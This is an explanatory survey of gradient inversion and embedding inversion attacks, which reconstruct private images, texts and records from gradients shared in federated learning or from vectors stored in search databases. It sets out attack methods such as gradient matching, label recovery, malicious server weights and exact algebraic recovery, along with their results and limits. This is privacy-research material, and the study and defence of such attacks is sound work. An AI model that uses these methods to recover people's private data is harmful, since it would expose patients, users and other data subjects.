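# Gradient inversion and embedding inversion: reconstructing private inputs from shared gradients and stored vectors

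## What is shared in place of data, and what it means to invert it

Many machine learning systems share numbers that a model computes from private data, such as a photograph or a medical note, instead of the data itself. Gradient inversion and embedding inversion are attacks that try to reconstruct the data from those numbers. In gradient inversion, the numbers are a gradient, which a phone or a hospital sends out while helping to train a shared model. In embedding inversion, they are an embedding, a vector that a search system stores so that it can find texts or images by meaning.

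Private inputs can be reconstructed from gradients and embeddings, which engineers for years widely assumed were safe to share. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, reconstructed training images almost pixel for pixel, and training sentences almost word for word, from gradients alone. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages from their embeddings (a token is a word or a piece of one). Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the same attack to a commercial OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small, and recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts word for word, ignoring capitals and stray spaces.

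### Gradients and federated learning

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce the network's errors. The smallest case has one parameter w and predicts w·x for an input x. Suppose w is 3, the input is 2 and the right answer y is 10. The prediction is 6 and the squared error is (6 − 10)² = 16. The derivative of that error with respect to w is 2(wx − y)x, which is −16, so a slightly larger w would give a smaller error. A training step multiplies the derivative by a small step size and subtracts the result from w. With a step size of 0.05, w goes from 3 to 3.8 and the prediction from 6 to 7.6.

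A real network has thousands to many billions of parameters, and the training program computes one such derivative for each; the full list of derivatives is the gradient. For a model f with parameters W, an error measure ℓ and an example x with label y, the gradient is g = ∂ℓ(f(x; W), y)/∂W, and the training step is W ← W − ηg, where η is the step size, or learning rate. The program usually averages the gradients over a batch of several examples before taking the step.

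This procedure does not require all the examples to be in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) based federated learning on this fact in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A server sends the current parameters to a random selection of data holders, called clients. Each client computes an update from its own data and sends back only the update. The server then combines the updates and starts another round.

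The simpler of McMahan and colleagues' two protocols is FedSGD. Client k computes the average gradient g_k over its n_k examples and sends it to the server, which takes one step, W ← W − η Σ (n_k/n) g_k, where n is the number of examples across the participating clients. In FedAvg, the client splits its data into batches of size B, goes through them E times, takes a step after each batch, and returns the final parameters. A client with 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes takes 300 steps before it sends anything. McMahan and colleagues wanted to reduce communication because phones upload slowly, and FedAvg cut the number of rounds 10- to 100-fold. The server can subtract the parameters it sent out from the ones that come back, which gives it the total change over the 300 steps but not the individual steps.

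The case for privacy was that raw data never leaves the device and the server can discard an update once it has applied it. McMahan and colleagues also cited the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that no computation on data can add information about that data. An update can therefore never contain more information than the raw examples, and they expected it to contain much less. In *Federated Learning*, McMahan and Ramage (2017) presented the method to the public, with Google's phone keyboard as the first test, and promised better models "all while ensuring privacy". They also described secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol not yet in production that would let the server decrypt only an average over hundreds or thousands of users.

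The inequality is weak reassurance, because it still allows the gradient to contain all the information in the data. The gradient's size doesn't protect the data either. One of the networks that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters, while a digit image in that dataset has 784 pixels, so the gradient of a single image contains over 2,000 numbers for every pixel. The original paper describes the danger in a footnote. If a model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the gradient is non-zero only for words that the user typed, so anyone holding it can see which words those were. McMahan and colleagues thought that a sum of many gradients from a dense network would be a harder target, "though attacks are still possible".

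### Embeddings, vector databases and retrieval

An embedder is a model that turns a passage into a vector of fixed length. It splits the passage into tokens, gives each token a vector, and passes these vectors through many layers that make each one depend on the others around it. In a common design, it then averages them into one vector. GTR-base, an open model that recurs in this research, produces 768 numbers whether the input is three words or three paragraphs, and text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536. Developers train embedders so that related texts have vectors that are close together. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

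A vector database makes a collection searchable by this closeness. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The operator cuts documents into chunks, runs each through the embedder and stores the vectors. When a user asks a question, the system embeds it with the same model. The database then returns the identifiers of the k stored vectors closest to the question's vector (*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, 2026). A search for bad reactions to penicillin can therefore turn up a note about a rash after amoxicillin, though the two share hardly any words. In retrieval-augmented generation, which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2020, the system fetches the matching chunks, sometimes re-ranks them with a second model, and places them in the prompt of a language model, which writes the answer.

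The database only needs to return identifiers, so the owner can keep the text while a hosting company stores only vectors. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) says people traditionally regarded this arrangement as privacy-preserving, understandably, since no engineer can read the stored numbers. But these vectors can also hold a lot of information. *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, Jack Morris's article in the online magazine The Gradient, puts a 768-number embedding at 24,576 bits. A passage of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 needs at most 480 bits.

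The hosting company is the most obvious holder of the vectors. Any employee there or at the data owner who can read the database also has them, as does a thief who copies it. Elaasar and Lopes note that there are also copies in memory caches and in traffic between services. Users' questions pass through the same embedder and can reveal more than the documents. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) consider school pupils who mention a name, an age or a relative's illness while asking for homework help. The problem extends beyond text. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) considers a thief who steals a database of face embeddings and wants a picture good enough to log in as the enrolled person. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes checklists of software risks, gave the subject its own category, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*,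 which includes unauthorised access among the risks. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition keeps the category.

### The common problem

The attacker holds numbers z = F(x), where x is the private input and F is the computation that produced z from it. The attacker knows F, or can at least run it, and looks for a plausible input x̂ for which F(x̂) matches z. In FedSGD, F computes the gradient at the current parameters, and x includes the labels. In FedAvg, F is the client's entire local training run. In a vector database, F is the embedder. To match F(x̂) to z, Zhu and colleagues minimise the squared distance between them, while Morris and colleagues maximise their cosine similarity. Model inversion, an older attack, starts from a trained model or its outputs instead.

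The word "plausible" is needed because more than one input may match the gradient. In the one-parameter example above, the gradient −16 came from x = 2 and y = 10, but x = 1 with y = 11 and x = 4 with y = 14 also give −16. More parameters mean more equations, so fewer candidates fit. Averaging over a batch increases the number of candidates again, since many examples share one gradient and their order doesn't affect it.

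An attacker can then fall back on a prior, meaning advance knowledge of what inputs look like. *SoK*, a survey of gradient inversion by Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), gives a general formula in which the attacker minimises the distance between gradients plus a weighted penalty, for instance on images whose neighbouring pixels differ too sharply. Ambiguity seems to be a small problem for short texts. Morris and colleagues assume that two texts so rarely share an embedding that a cosine similarity of exactly 1 confirms the guess.

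A prior also makes success harder to interpret. Many health prompts use a stock phrase such as "What are the symptoms of...", so a decoder could guess part of them without an embedding. Elaasar and Lopes did not test a decoder without embeddings, so it is unclear how much of their 47.4% comes from the vectors.

### The attacker's position

What the attacker can do with F depends on where they stand.

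| Attacker | What they hold (z) | Access to F |
|---|---|---|
| Passive server, FedSGD | A client's gradient | Full, since the server sent out the parameters |
| Passive server, FedAvg | A client's total parameter change | Partial, since the order of the batches and perhaps other training details are unknown |
| Active server | A gradient or update from a model it has altered | Full or partial as above, plus the power to change F |
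| Holder of vectors, with queries | Embeddings | Can run the embedder on any text, but may be unable to look inside |
| Holder of vectors, without queries | Embeddings | None |

A passive server, called "honest-but-curious" in the literature, follows the protocol and analyses what arrives, so clients have nothing to notice. An active server sends out parameters chosen to make the gradient easier to invert. Du and colleagues think clients can easily detect this, and they rank it as the least realistic of six levels of assumption. The lowest level assumes only what any server has: the gradient, the model, the dimensions of the data and the number of examples. General priors come next, followed by the distribution of the client's data, the settings of its local training, and statistics that some networks compute over each batch. Du and colleagues regard the training settings as normally hidden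 from the server, but this is debatable because in McMahan and colleagues' algorithm E, B and η are the same for all clients, and whoever runs the training would know them. The dispute over how realistic gradient inversion is centres on such assumptions.

Clients can be attackers as well as the server. The survey *Dealing Doubt* (2024) puts malicious clients in a separate class, and Zhu and colleagues point out that when participants exchange gradients directly, without a server, any of them can attack a neighbour.

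Most attacks on embeddings assume query access, which lets the attacker test guesses and collect many pairs of text and vector. This is realistic when the embedder is a public download or a paid service open to anyone. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker has only a dump of vectors from an unknown embedder they cannot query, and knows that the hidden documents are text in, say, English. An attacker who starts without knowing the embedder may also be able to identify it and then query it. Raelijohn and colleagues show that someone who can only query a search system over public documents can use the documents it returns to work out which of several candidate embedders it uses.

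### Measuring a reconstruction

The basic measure for images is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between original and reconstructed pixels. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Zhu and colleagues' method kept the MSE below 0.03 on four datasets where an earlier method exceeded 0.2. Many papers instead report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10·log₁₀(M²/MSE) decibels, where M is the largest possible pixel value. A higher PSNR is better. MSEs of 0.03 and 0.2 correspond to about 15 and 7 decibels. Both measures average over the whole picture, so a reconstruction can score well if the background matches closely, even if a face is blurred.

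For text, exact match is the share of passages reconstructed word for word. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of reconstructed tokens that occur in the original and the share of original tokens that occur in the reconstruction, regardless of order. BLEU takes order into account. It computes the share of the reconstruction's word sequences that also occur in the original, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers it if the reconstruction is too short. Papers usually give F1 and BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100. Cosine similarity compares the embedding of the reconstruction with the embedding the attacker started from, so an attacker can compute it without knowing the original text, but it is a poor guide to whether the wording is right. With an older OpenAI embedder, Morris and colleagues reached a cosine of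 0.99 on passages of about 32 tokens and recovered 60.9% of them exactly. They reached the same cosine on passages of about 81 tokens but recovered only 8% exactly.

None of these scores measures harm. For example, an attacker might reconstruct the invented record "Anna Weber was diagnosed with leukaemia last spring" as "Last spring leukaemia was found in Anna Weber". Six of the eight words match, for a token F1 of 75, but BLEU is 0 because no three-word sequence matches. The reconstruction still reveals the patient and her illness. If the attacker instead recovered the original sentence with "asthma" in place of "leukaemia", BLEU would be 59, but the diagnosis would be wrong.

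Experiments also show that a reconstruction can get most of the wording wrong and still leak private facts. Morris and colleagues inverted embeddings of clinical notes that contained fake names added by other researchers. Their simplest model, which makes one guess and never revises it, had a BLEU score of only 4.9 but recovered 40% of first names and 10.8% of full names. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) argue in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* that someone who steals a database wants confidential facts and has little use for exact wording. They reconstructed emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and for one embedder the token F1 was only 21.6, yet GPT-4, acting as judge, found a leak in 92% of the reconstructions. One email about printing, a picture that was making money and St. Lucie County came back as "Congratulations St Lucie printing. yes my picture making the money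 so exciting now!!!" The 92% should be read with some caution, because GPT-4 had to decide only whether a reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original, and revealing an email's topic is enough to meet that standard.

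## Searching for an input whose gradient matches

In FedSGD, a passive server can compute the gradient of any guess about a client's data and compare it with the gradient the client sent. Gradient matching uses this comparison to search for the data, starting from random noise and gradually changing it until its gradient resembles the client's.

### The search, step by step

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, write the usual procedure as a short algorithm:

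1. Work out the labels from the client's gradient. (Early attacks searched for the labels and inputs together.)
2. Fill a dummy batch of the right size with random numbers.
3. Compute the dummy batch's gradient on the model the client used.
4. Measure its distance from the client's gradient, and add a penalty if the dummy images look implausible.
5. Compute how this total changes with each pixel, and move every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it.
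6. Return to step 3. Guo and colleagues repeat the loop 24,000 times.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the x that minimises D(∂ℓ(f(x; W), y)/∂W, g) + λR(x). Here g is the client's gradient, D is a distance, R is the penalty (or regularisation term), and λ sets its weight. Unlike ordinary training, the attack adjusts the data and keeps the parameters fixed. Step 5 differentiates an expression that already contains derivatives, so the attack requires the model's second derivatives.

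In the one-parameter model from the previous section, the parameter w is 3, the client's gradient is −16, and the attacker knows that y is 10. The attacker searches for an input x whose gradient, 2(3x − 10)x, matches the client's. For a first guess of x = 3, the gradient is −6, and its squared distance from −16 is 100. The derivative of that distance with respect to x is 320, so a step of size 0.001 moves the guess to 2.68, where the gradient is about −10.5. Further steps lead to the true input, 2. However, a search that starts at x = 1 ends at 4/3, where the gradient is also exactly −16. The distance is zero at both inputs, so the attacker can't use it to determine which one is correct.

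### From Deep Leakage to GradInversion

In 2019, Zhu and colleagues searched for images and labels at the same time, using the squared Euclidean distance and no penalty. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, estimates the curvature of the objective from earlier steps and works best on smooth functions. So in the networks they attacked, they replaced ReLU, a common activation function that has a kink at zero, with the smooth sigmoid, and removed the strides by which convolutional layers skip positions. All the networks had random, untrained parameters.

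Batches were harder to reconstruct. Eight images have 8! = 40,320 orderings with the same average gradient, and a search that updated the whole batch at once converged very slowly. Zhu and colleagues updated one image at a time instead, but the attack still worked only for batches of up to eight images and resolutions up to 64×64 pixels.

The joint search often settled on a wrong label. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the attacker can read the label directly from the gradient. A classifier's last layer computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to a class's score is p − 1 for the correct class and p for any other, where p is the class's probability. If three classes have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the first is correct, the derivatives are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The client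 doesn't send these derivatives, but it does send the gradient of the weights leading to each class, which is the class's derivative multiplied by the previous layer's outputs. With ReLU or sigmoid activations, those outputs are never negative, so only the correct class's weights have a negative gradient. This rule found every label in tests on three datasets, where Zhu and colleagues' method found between 79% and 90%. It works only on the gradient of a single example.

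In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) designed an attack to work on realistic, trained networks. They argued that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model already fits an example, while its direction carries information about the content. So they replaced the squared distance with 1 minus the cosine similarity, which ignores length. They also penalised total variation, the sum of differences between neighbouring pixels. For the optimiser, they replaced L-BFGS with Adam, which is standard for neural networks, and used only the sign of each derivative. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels from their comparison of the old and new methods on 100 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 photographs in ten classes.

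| Network | Squared distance with L-BFGS | Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Small smooth network, untrained | 46.3 | 18.0 |
| Small smooth network, trained | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| ResNet, untrained | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.9 | 14.0 |

The old method was nearly perfect on the kind of network it was designed for and poor on the others. ResNets are widely used deep convolutional networks, so the bottom row is the most relevant to practice. In a smaller test on ten images, removing the total variation penalty lowered reconstruction quality by only 0.2 decibels. Going back to the squared distance lowered it by 5 decibels and going back to L-BFGS lowered it by 15, so the changes of optimiser and distance accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

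Geiping and colleagues also reconstructed single 224×224 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, through a trained network of 152 layers. The quality depended heavily on the picture. Two photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, came out clearly, but the reconstruction of a black swan was almost unusable. From the average gradient of 100 small images, they recovered only a few recognisable pictures.

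The earlier experiments assumed that the attacker knows the labels. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found another assumption in their code. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer by their mean and variance over the current batch. The code gave the attacker these statistics for the private batch, although clients don't need to share them. When the attacker had only the averages over all the training data, the reconstructions of a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images lost some detail, and the reconstruction of a single ImageNet photograph became unrecognisable.

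*See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) presents GradInversion, an attack with an explicit penalty that grows when the mean and variance of the dummy batch differ from the private batch's in any layer. Separate searches tend to place the same object in different positions, because convolutional networks respond similarly to an object wherever it is in the picture. The attack therefore runs several searches from different noise, aligns their results and penalises any search whose result is far from the average. The paper also extends label recovery to batches, with 98% accuracy for 96 images, provided that no two images share a label.

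They tested these additions on batches of eight ImageNet photographs. Pure noise had a PSNR of 10.0 decibels, and gradient matching alone raised it only to 10.8. The penalties for unrealistic images brought it to 12.1, and the coordinated searches to 12.9. The distance between the gradients also fell at each stage, so besides making the pictures look natural, the penalties led the search to closer matches than it had found without them.

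In a batch of 48, about 28% of the reconstructions were closer to their original than to any other image in the dataset. This figure is hard to generalize to federated learning because the main experiments assume the attacker has the exact batch statistics. Yin and colleagues say that distributed training commonly requires clients to share them, but Du and colleagues call this a strong assumption. When GradInversion used dataset-wide averages instead, its PSNR for eight images fell to 11.2, slightly below the 11.7 of Geiping and colleagues' method. It still did better on LPIPS (0.63 against 0.75, where lower is better), which measures the distance between two images using features extracted by a neural network.

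### Searching among the images a generator can produce

An image generator is a stronger prior. It is a network trained to turn a short list of random numbers, the latent vector z, into a realistic picture G(z). The attacker adjusts z instead of the pixels and compares the gradient that G(z) produces with the client's. This makes the search space much smaller. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a generator with 100 latent numbers, while a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values.

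The disadvantage is that the generator may be unable to produce the private image. Jeon and colleagues found that the search over z quickly reached a plausible picture, but then the gradient distance stopped falling. They added a second stage, which keeps z fixed and adjusts the generator's parameters to fit each image. With batches of four ImageNet images at 64×64 pixels and an untrained network, searching over pixels gave 13.8 decibels, searching over z gave 14.3, and the two stages together gave 15.6. Their generator had also been trained on ImageNet, which favoured the attack. They also showed how an attacker without a suitable generator could train one from the many gradients that clients send during federated learning.

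Guo and colleagues tested what happens when the generator doesn't suit the data, using an attack that searches only over z with a generator trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, the reconstructions didn't even show the right kind of object. On ImageNet they did, even when Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise, because the generator received the correct class label and needed nothing else to produce the right kind of object. Such a picture reveals the label, which may be sensitive, but it isn't evidence that the attacker recovered the client's photograph.

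Two other generator attacks did reconstruct individual pixels. One trains a new generator for each gradient, but it worked only on networks with sigmoid activations, which are now rare. The other learns to map gradients directly to images and needs a dataset similar to the client's. Guo and colleagues conclude that generator attacks pose a "minimal threat", but they did not test Jeon and colleagues' two-stage search, so their conclusion is less certain for that method.

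### Why the search is hard

Different inputs can have the same gradient, even in a large model. Jeon and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and Blaschko, who called such inputs "twin data". In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), Badiya, Manna and colleagues found many near-twins in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and add a position vector to each. Their clients used LoRA, which freezes a pretrained model and trains only small added matrices, so each client shared far fewer numbers. The position vectors were also frozen, so their gradients weren't shared. Searches from different starting points produced images that had jumbled patches but almost the same gradients as the original. Using a generator made this less common but didn't prevent it.

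Badiya and colleagues then had the server add trainable position vectors to the layers. The gradients of these vectors carry information about where each patch belongs, and adding them raised the PSNR of the reconstructions by 10.1 decibels on CIFAR-10 and by 7.8 on 128×128 face images, mostly with one image per gradient. Badiya and colleagues call the server honest-but-curious because it announces the design before training and then follows the protocol. But choosing an architecture that leaks more gives the server some of the power of an active attacker.

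Larger batches and images also add unknowns. One CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, while eight ImageNet photographs have about 1.2 million. Guo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the number of pixel values in the batch. The proof assumes the objective is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Even the one-parameter example above has two lowest points, so the theorem is weak evidence about real networks.

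Their experiments are more informative. They ran Geiping and colleagues' attack on 64 images from each dataset, using an 18-layer ResNet except when comparing architectures. Reconstructions got worse as batch size and resolution increased, as expected, and also when images in a batch shared a label. For four CIFAR-10 images, the PSNR was 22.0 decibels when all the labels differed, 20.0 when two images shared a label, 18.4 when three did and 14.0 when all four did. Images of the same class tend to have similar gradients, so their contributions to the average are hard to separate.

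The gradients of different images become more alike as a model trains, and Guo and colleagues found trained models harder to attack than untrained ones. Du and colleagues report that the attacks work only early in training.

The evidence conflicts on whether deeper networks are harder to attack. *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) predicts that they are, because they require more computation and can have more misleading local optima. Guo and colleagues' results support this, since attacking one image through a 50-layer ResNet worked less well than attacking a batch of 64 through an 18-layer one. But Geiping and colleagues, who devised the attack, found that depth made very little difference. Yin and colleagues got better reconstructions from a 50-layer network than from an 18-layer one (11.8 against 10.7 decibels), and better still from a 50-layer network with stronger pretraining. Yin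 and colleagues had the private batch statistics, which may account for part of the disagreement. Relying on depth for protection seems unwise.

The studies also differ on FedAvg, where the attacker must imitate the client's whole local training run. Geiping and colleagues reconstructed a single image, the easiest case, just as well after 100 local steps as after one. Guo and colleagues tried nine combinations of batch size and number of passes on CIFAR-100. An attacker who knew all the training settings reached between 11.5 and 15.2 decibels, and one who treated the update as an ordinary gradient reached at most 11.6. They conclude that FedAvg itself offers some resistance.

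Guo and colleagues consider gradient matching the most practical kind of attack, despite its poor results, because it needs only what the server already has. Attacks by an active server recovered far more in their tests, in one case at least 60 of 64 images exactly. But Guo and colleagues, like Du and colleagues, expect clients to notice the server's tampering.

### When the data must obey the rules of an environment

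In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns which actions earn the most reward. Each training example is a transition (s, a, r, s′), which records the agent's state, the action it took, the reward it got and the next state. In the federated version, several agents keep their transitions private and share gradients. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) studies whether an attacker can reconstruct the transitions from the gradients.

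The agents train a network Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward of taking action a in state s. The loss is ½(Q(s, a) − y)², where the target y is r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The gradient is (Q(s, a) − y) times the derivative of Q(s, a) with respect to the parameters, so the reward and the next state affect the gradient only through y. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 followed by a state worth 10 gives y = 10, and so does a reward of 5.5 followed by a state worth 5. The search can therefore match the gradient exactly with a transition that could never occur in the environment.

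He and Anle add three penalties to the search. The first keeps the state close to what the attacker knows of typical states, the second keeps the reward within its possible range, and the third keeps the next state close to a model's prediction from s and a. The third is especially useful because, once s′ is fixed, only one reward gives the right y. The attacker needs some prior data for this, which He and Anle limit to 0.3% of the training set.

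To test whether the penalties remove the ambiguity, they started ten searches from different noise for each gradient and measured how far apart the reconstructed states were. They report that the average distance fell by more than 60%, but their figures show a drop that large only for the game Breakout (62%). The drop was 55% for the game Seaquest and 19% for Ant, a simulated robot. Some of this agreement is automatic, since a penalty that pulls every search towards typical states brings the results closer together whether or not they are correct.

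Comparisons with the true states provide better evidence. When He and Anle raised the weight of the state penalty from 0 to 1 while keeping the other two penalties, the PSNR of reconstructed screens rose from 40.3 to 46.3 decibels in Pong and from 39.8 to 51.3 in Q*bert. At a weight of 10, both scores fell. Even with all three penalties, gradients averaged over more than three transitions often produced only noise in Pong. But in Hopper, a simulated robot whose state is a short list of numbers instead of a picture, the mean squared error was only 0.0003 for a batch of ten.

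## Solving for the inputs exactly from one layer's gradient

Gradient matching searches for a client's inputs and usually finds only approximations. For a fully connected layer, a common type in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, an attacker can instead calculate the inputs by algebra, with no prior and with errors far too small to see. If the layer is the first in the network, those inputs are the client's data.

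### A neuron that responds to one example

A neuron in such a layer computes z = w·x + b, where w is its list of weights and b is a single number called the bias. ReLU then passes z on if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. Let c be the derivative of the batch's average error with respect to z for one example. Raising the bias by a small amount raises z by the same amount, so the example adds c to the bias gradient. Raising a weight changes z in proportion to the input value that the weight multiplies, so the example adds c·x to the weight gradient. If z is negative, small changes make no difference to the output, and the example adds nothing to either. For the whole batch:

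- weight gradient = Σ cᵢxᵢ
- bias gradient = Σ cᵢ

The neuron's weight gradient and bias gradient are both sums over the examples that activate it. If only one example, x, activates it, the weight gradient is cx and the bias gradient is c, so dividing the first by the second gives x, the private input.

Suppose a client's batch contains x₁ = (1, 2) and x₂ = (3, 1). Only x₁ activates neuron A, with c = 0.5, so the client sends a weight gradient of (0.5, 1.0) and a bias gradient of 0.5 for that neuron. Their ratio is (1, 2), which is x₁. Both examples activate neuron B, x₁ with c = 0.2 and x₂ with c = 0.4. Its weight gradient is (1.4, 0.8) and its bias gradient is 0.6, so the ratio is about (2.33, 1.33), which matches neither example. But the server has already recovered x₁ from neuron A. Subtracting x₁'s share from neuron B's gradients leaves a weight gradient of (1.2, 0.4) and a bias gradient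 of 0.4, whose ratio is (3, 1), or x₂.

To do the subtraction, the server must know that x₁'s c at neuron B is 0.2. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) calculates it from the model. The server has all the parameters, so it can run x₁ through its own copy and compute c at every neuron once it knows the label, which it finds by trying each one. Suppose there are two classes, the model gives x₁ probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and only the first class's score depends on these neurons, with a weight of 2.5 on A's output and 1 on B's. The derivative of x₁'s error with respect to the first class's score is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 if that class is correct and 0.4 if it isn't. Averaging over two examples halves this, and multiplying by 2.5 gives c at A, which is either −0.75 or 0.5. The client's bias gradient at A is 0.5, so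 the second class is correct, and c at B is 0.4/2 × 1 = 0.2.

This calculation also shows whether a ratio is a real example. If the mixture (2.33, 1.33) were a single example, its c at B would have to be 0.6, but a single example's c can't exceed 0.5 there because a probability can't exceed 1. In general, no label makes a mixture reproduce the client's bias gradient. The server needs this check because subtracting a false example would corrupt everything it recovers afterwards.

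### Making isolated examples more common

If a neuron responded to each of 100 examples independently with probability 1/2, the probability that it responded to exactly one would be about 10⁻²⁸. Real neurons vary much more in how often they respond. For instance, a neuron whose weights point away from the average image responds only to unusual images. So even a passive server finds some examples that are the only ones a neuron responds to, and an active server can change the parameters to get more.

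*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) uses "trap weights", in which the positive weights are slightly smaller in magnitude than the negative ones. A typical image then makes z negative, and only an image that fits a neuron's particular pattern activates it. According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, this recovers about half the images in a batch of 100 with 1,000 neurons, and a smaller share of larger batches.

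In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) insert an extra layer called the imprint module. All its neurons compute the same weighted sum of the pixels, such as the average brightness, but each has a different bias. Each neuron therefore responds to every image brighter than its own threshold. Two neurons with neighbouring thresholds respond to the same images, except for any whose brightness lies between the thresholds. If exactly one image lies between them, subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's isolates it. Fowl and colleagues used 300 thresholds to reconstruct a batch of 64 CIFAR-10 images. When several images fell between the same two thresholds, the result could be a plain grey picture.

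Clients who inspect the model may notice such changes and expose the attack, as Bouros and Liavas (2026) note in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*. Participants typically agree on the architecture before training, as Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARES*, so an extra layer at the front of the network looks suspicious. The imprint module also works best with about four times as many neurons as examples in the batch. Trap weights don't change the architecture and are harder to spot. For ImageNet, Boenisch and colleagues shrink the positive weights by only 1%, which leaves a distribution very close to ordinary random weights, but for handwritten digits they need 30%. If the network starts with convolutional layers, the server must also set those layers to copy the image unchanged, which is unusual.

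### Why some examples can't be isolated

Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) prove in *Cutting Through Privacy* that, whatever its weights, a neuron can isolate an example only if that example is a vertex of the batch's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the whole batch. The neuron responds to every input on one side of the boundary w·x + b = 0, which is a straight line if each input has two values, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. To isolate an example, this boundary must separate it from all the others. If a batch has four points at the corners of a square and a fifth in the middle, the corners are the vertices, and a straight line can separate any one of them from the other points but can never separate the middle point.

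Diana and colleagues show that if n random points with d values each are spread evenly through a ball, the expected number of vertices grows no faster than n^((d−1)/(d+1)). When d is 2, the exponent is 1/3, so a batch eight times as large has about twice as many vertices. For CIFAR-10 images the exponent is above 0.999, so the bound does not rule out isolating almost every image. The bound therefore limits attacks severely on tables with few columns and only weakly on images, though Diana and colleagues note that real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests.

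The argument assumes a single cut. The imprint module makes two parallel cuts, and the thin slice between them can contain the square's middle point and none of its corners. A passive server can't place its own cuts, but it can avoid the limit in two other ways.

### Using all the neurons together

*SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) recovered whole batches exactly, even when no neuron isolated an example. Suppose the layer has m neurons and the batch has b examples of n values each. The weight gradients form a matrix G with m rows and n columns, and every row is a weighted sum of the same b inputs. So G = CX, where each row of X is an input and C contains the c of every example at every neuron. If b is smaller than both m and n, the rank of G is normally b, so the server can infer the batch size from G.

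Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, can split G into matrices L and R of the same shapes as C and X. Many such splits exist, so L and R are almost certainly not C and X themselves, but they differ from them only by a b × b matrix Q, with C = LQ and X = Q⁻¹R. For 20 photographs of 720×720 pixels, the attacker therefore has to find the 400 entries of Q instead of 31 million pixel values.

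ReLU makes it possible to find Q. In an untrained network, each neuron ignores about half of the examples, so about half of the entries in C are zero. The attacker works as follows:

1. Pick b − 1 neurons at random, hoping that all of them ignore the same example.
2. Find the vector q for which Lq is zero at those neurons. If the pick was lucky, q is a column of Q, apart from its scale.
3. Compute Lq for all m neurons. A correct q gives zeros at about half of them, while a wrong one gives far fewer.
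4. Repeat until there are b correct columns, then use the bias gradient to work out their scales.

With 20 examples per batch, the attack recovered 99 of 100 batches on each of four image datasets, in under three minutes per batch. On ImageNet, its reconstructions had a PSNR of 124 decibels, compared with 19.6 for Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching. Even at 100 decibels, the typical pixel error is only a hundred-thousandth of the pixel range.

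However, each extra example roughly doubles the number of picks the attacker needs. A batch of 16 takes about 180,000. For a batch of 24 and a layer of 200 neurons, two billion picks were often too few, and the success rate fell to 63%. Dimitrov and colleagues put the practical limit at around 25 examples, unless an approximate reconstruction from gradient matching guides the picks. With that guidance, they recovered six of ten batches of 100 small images.

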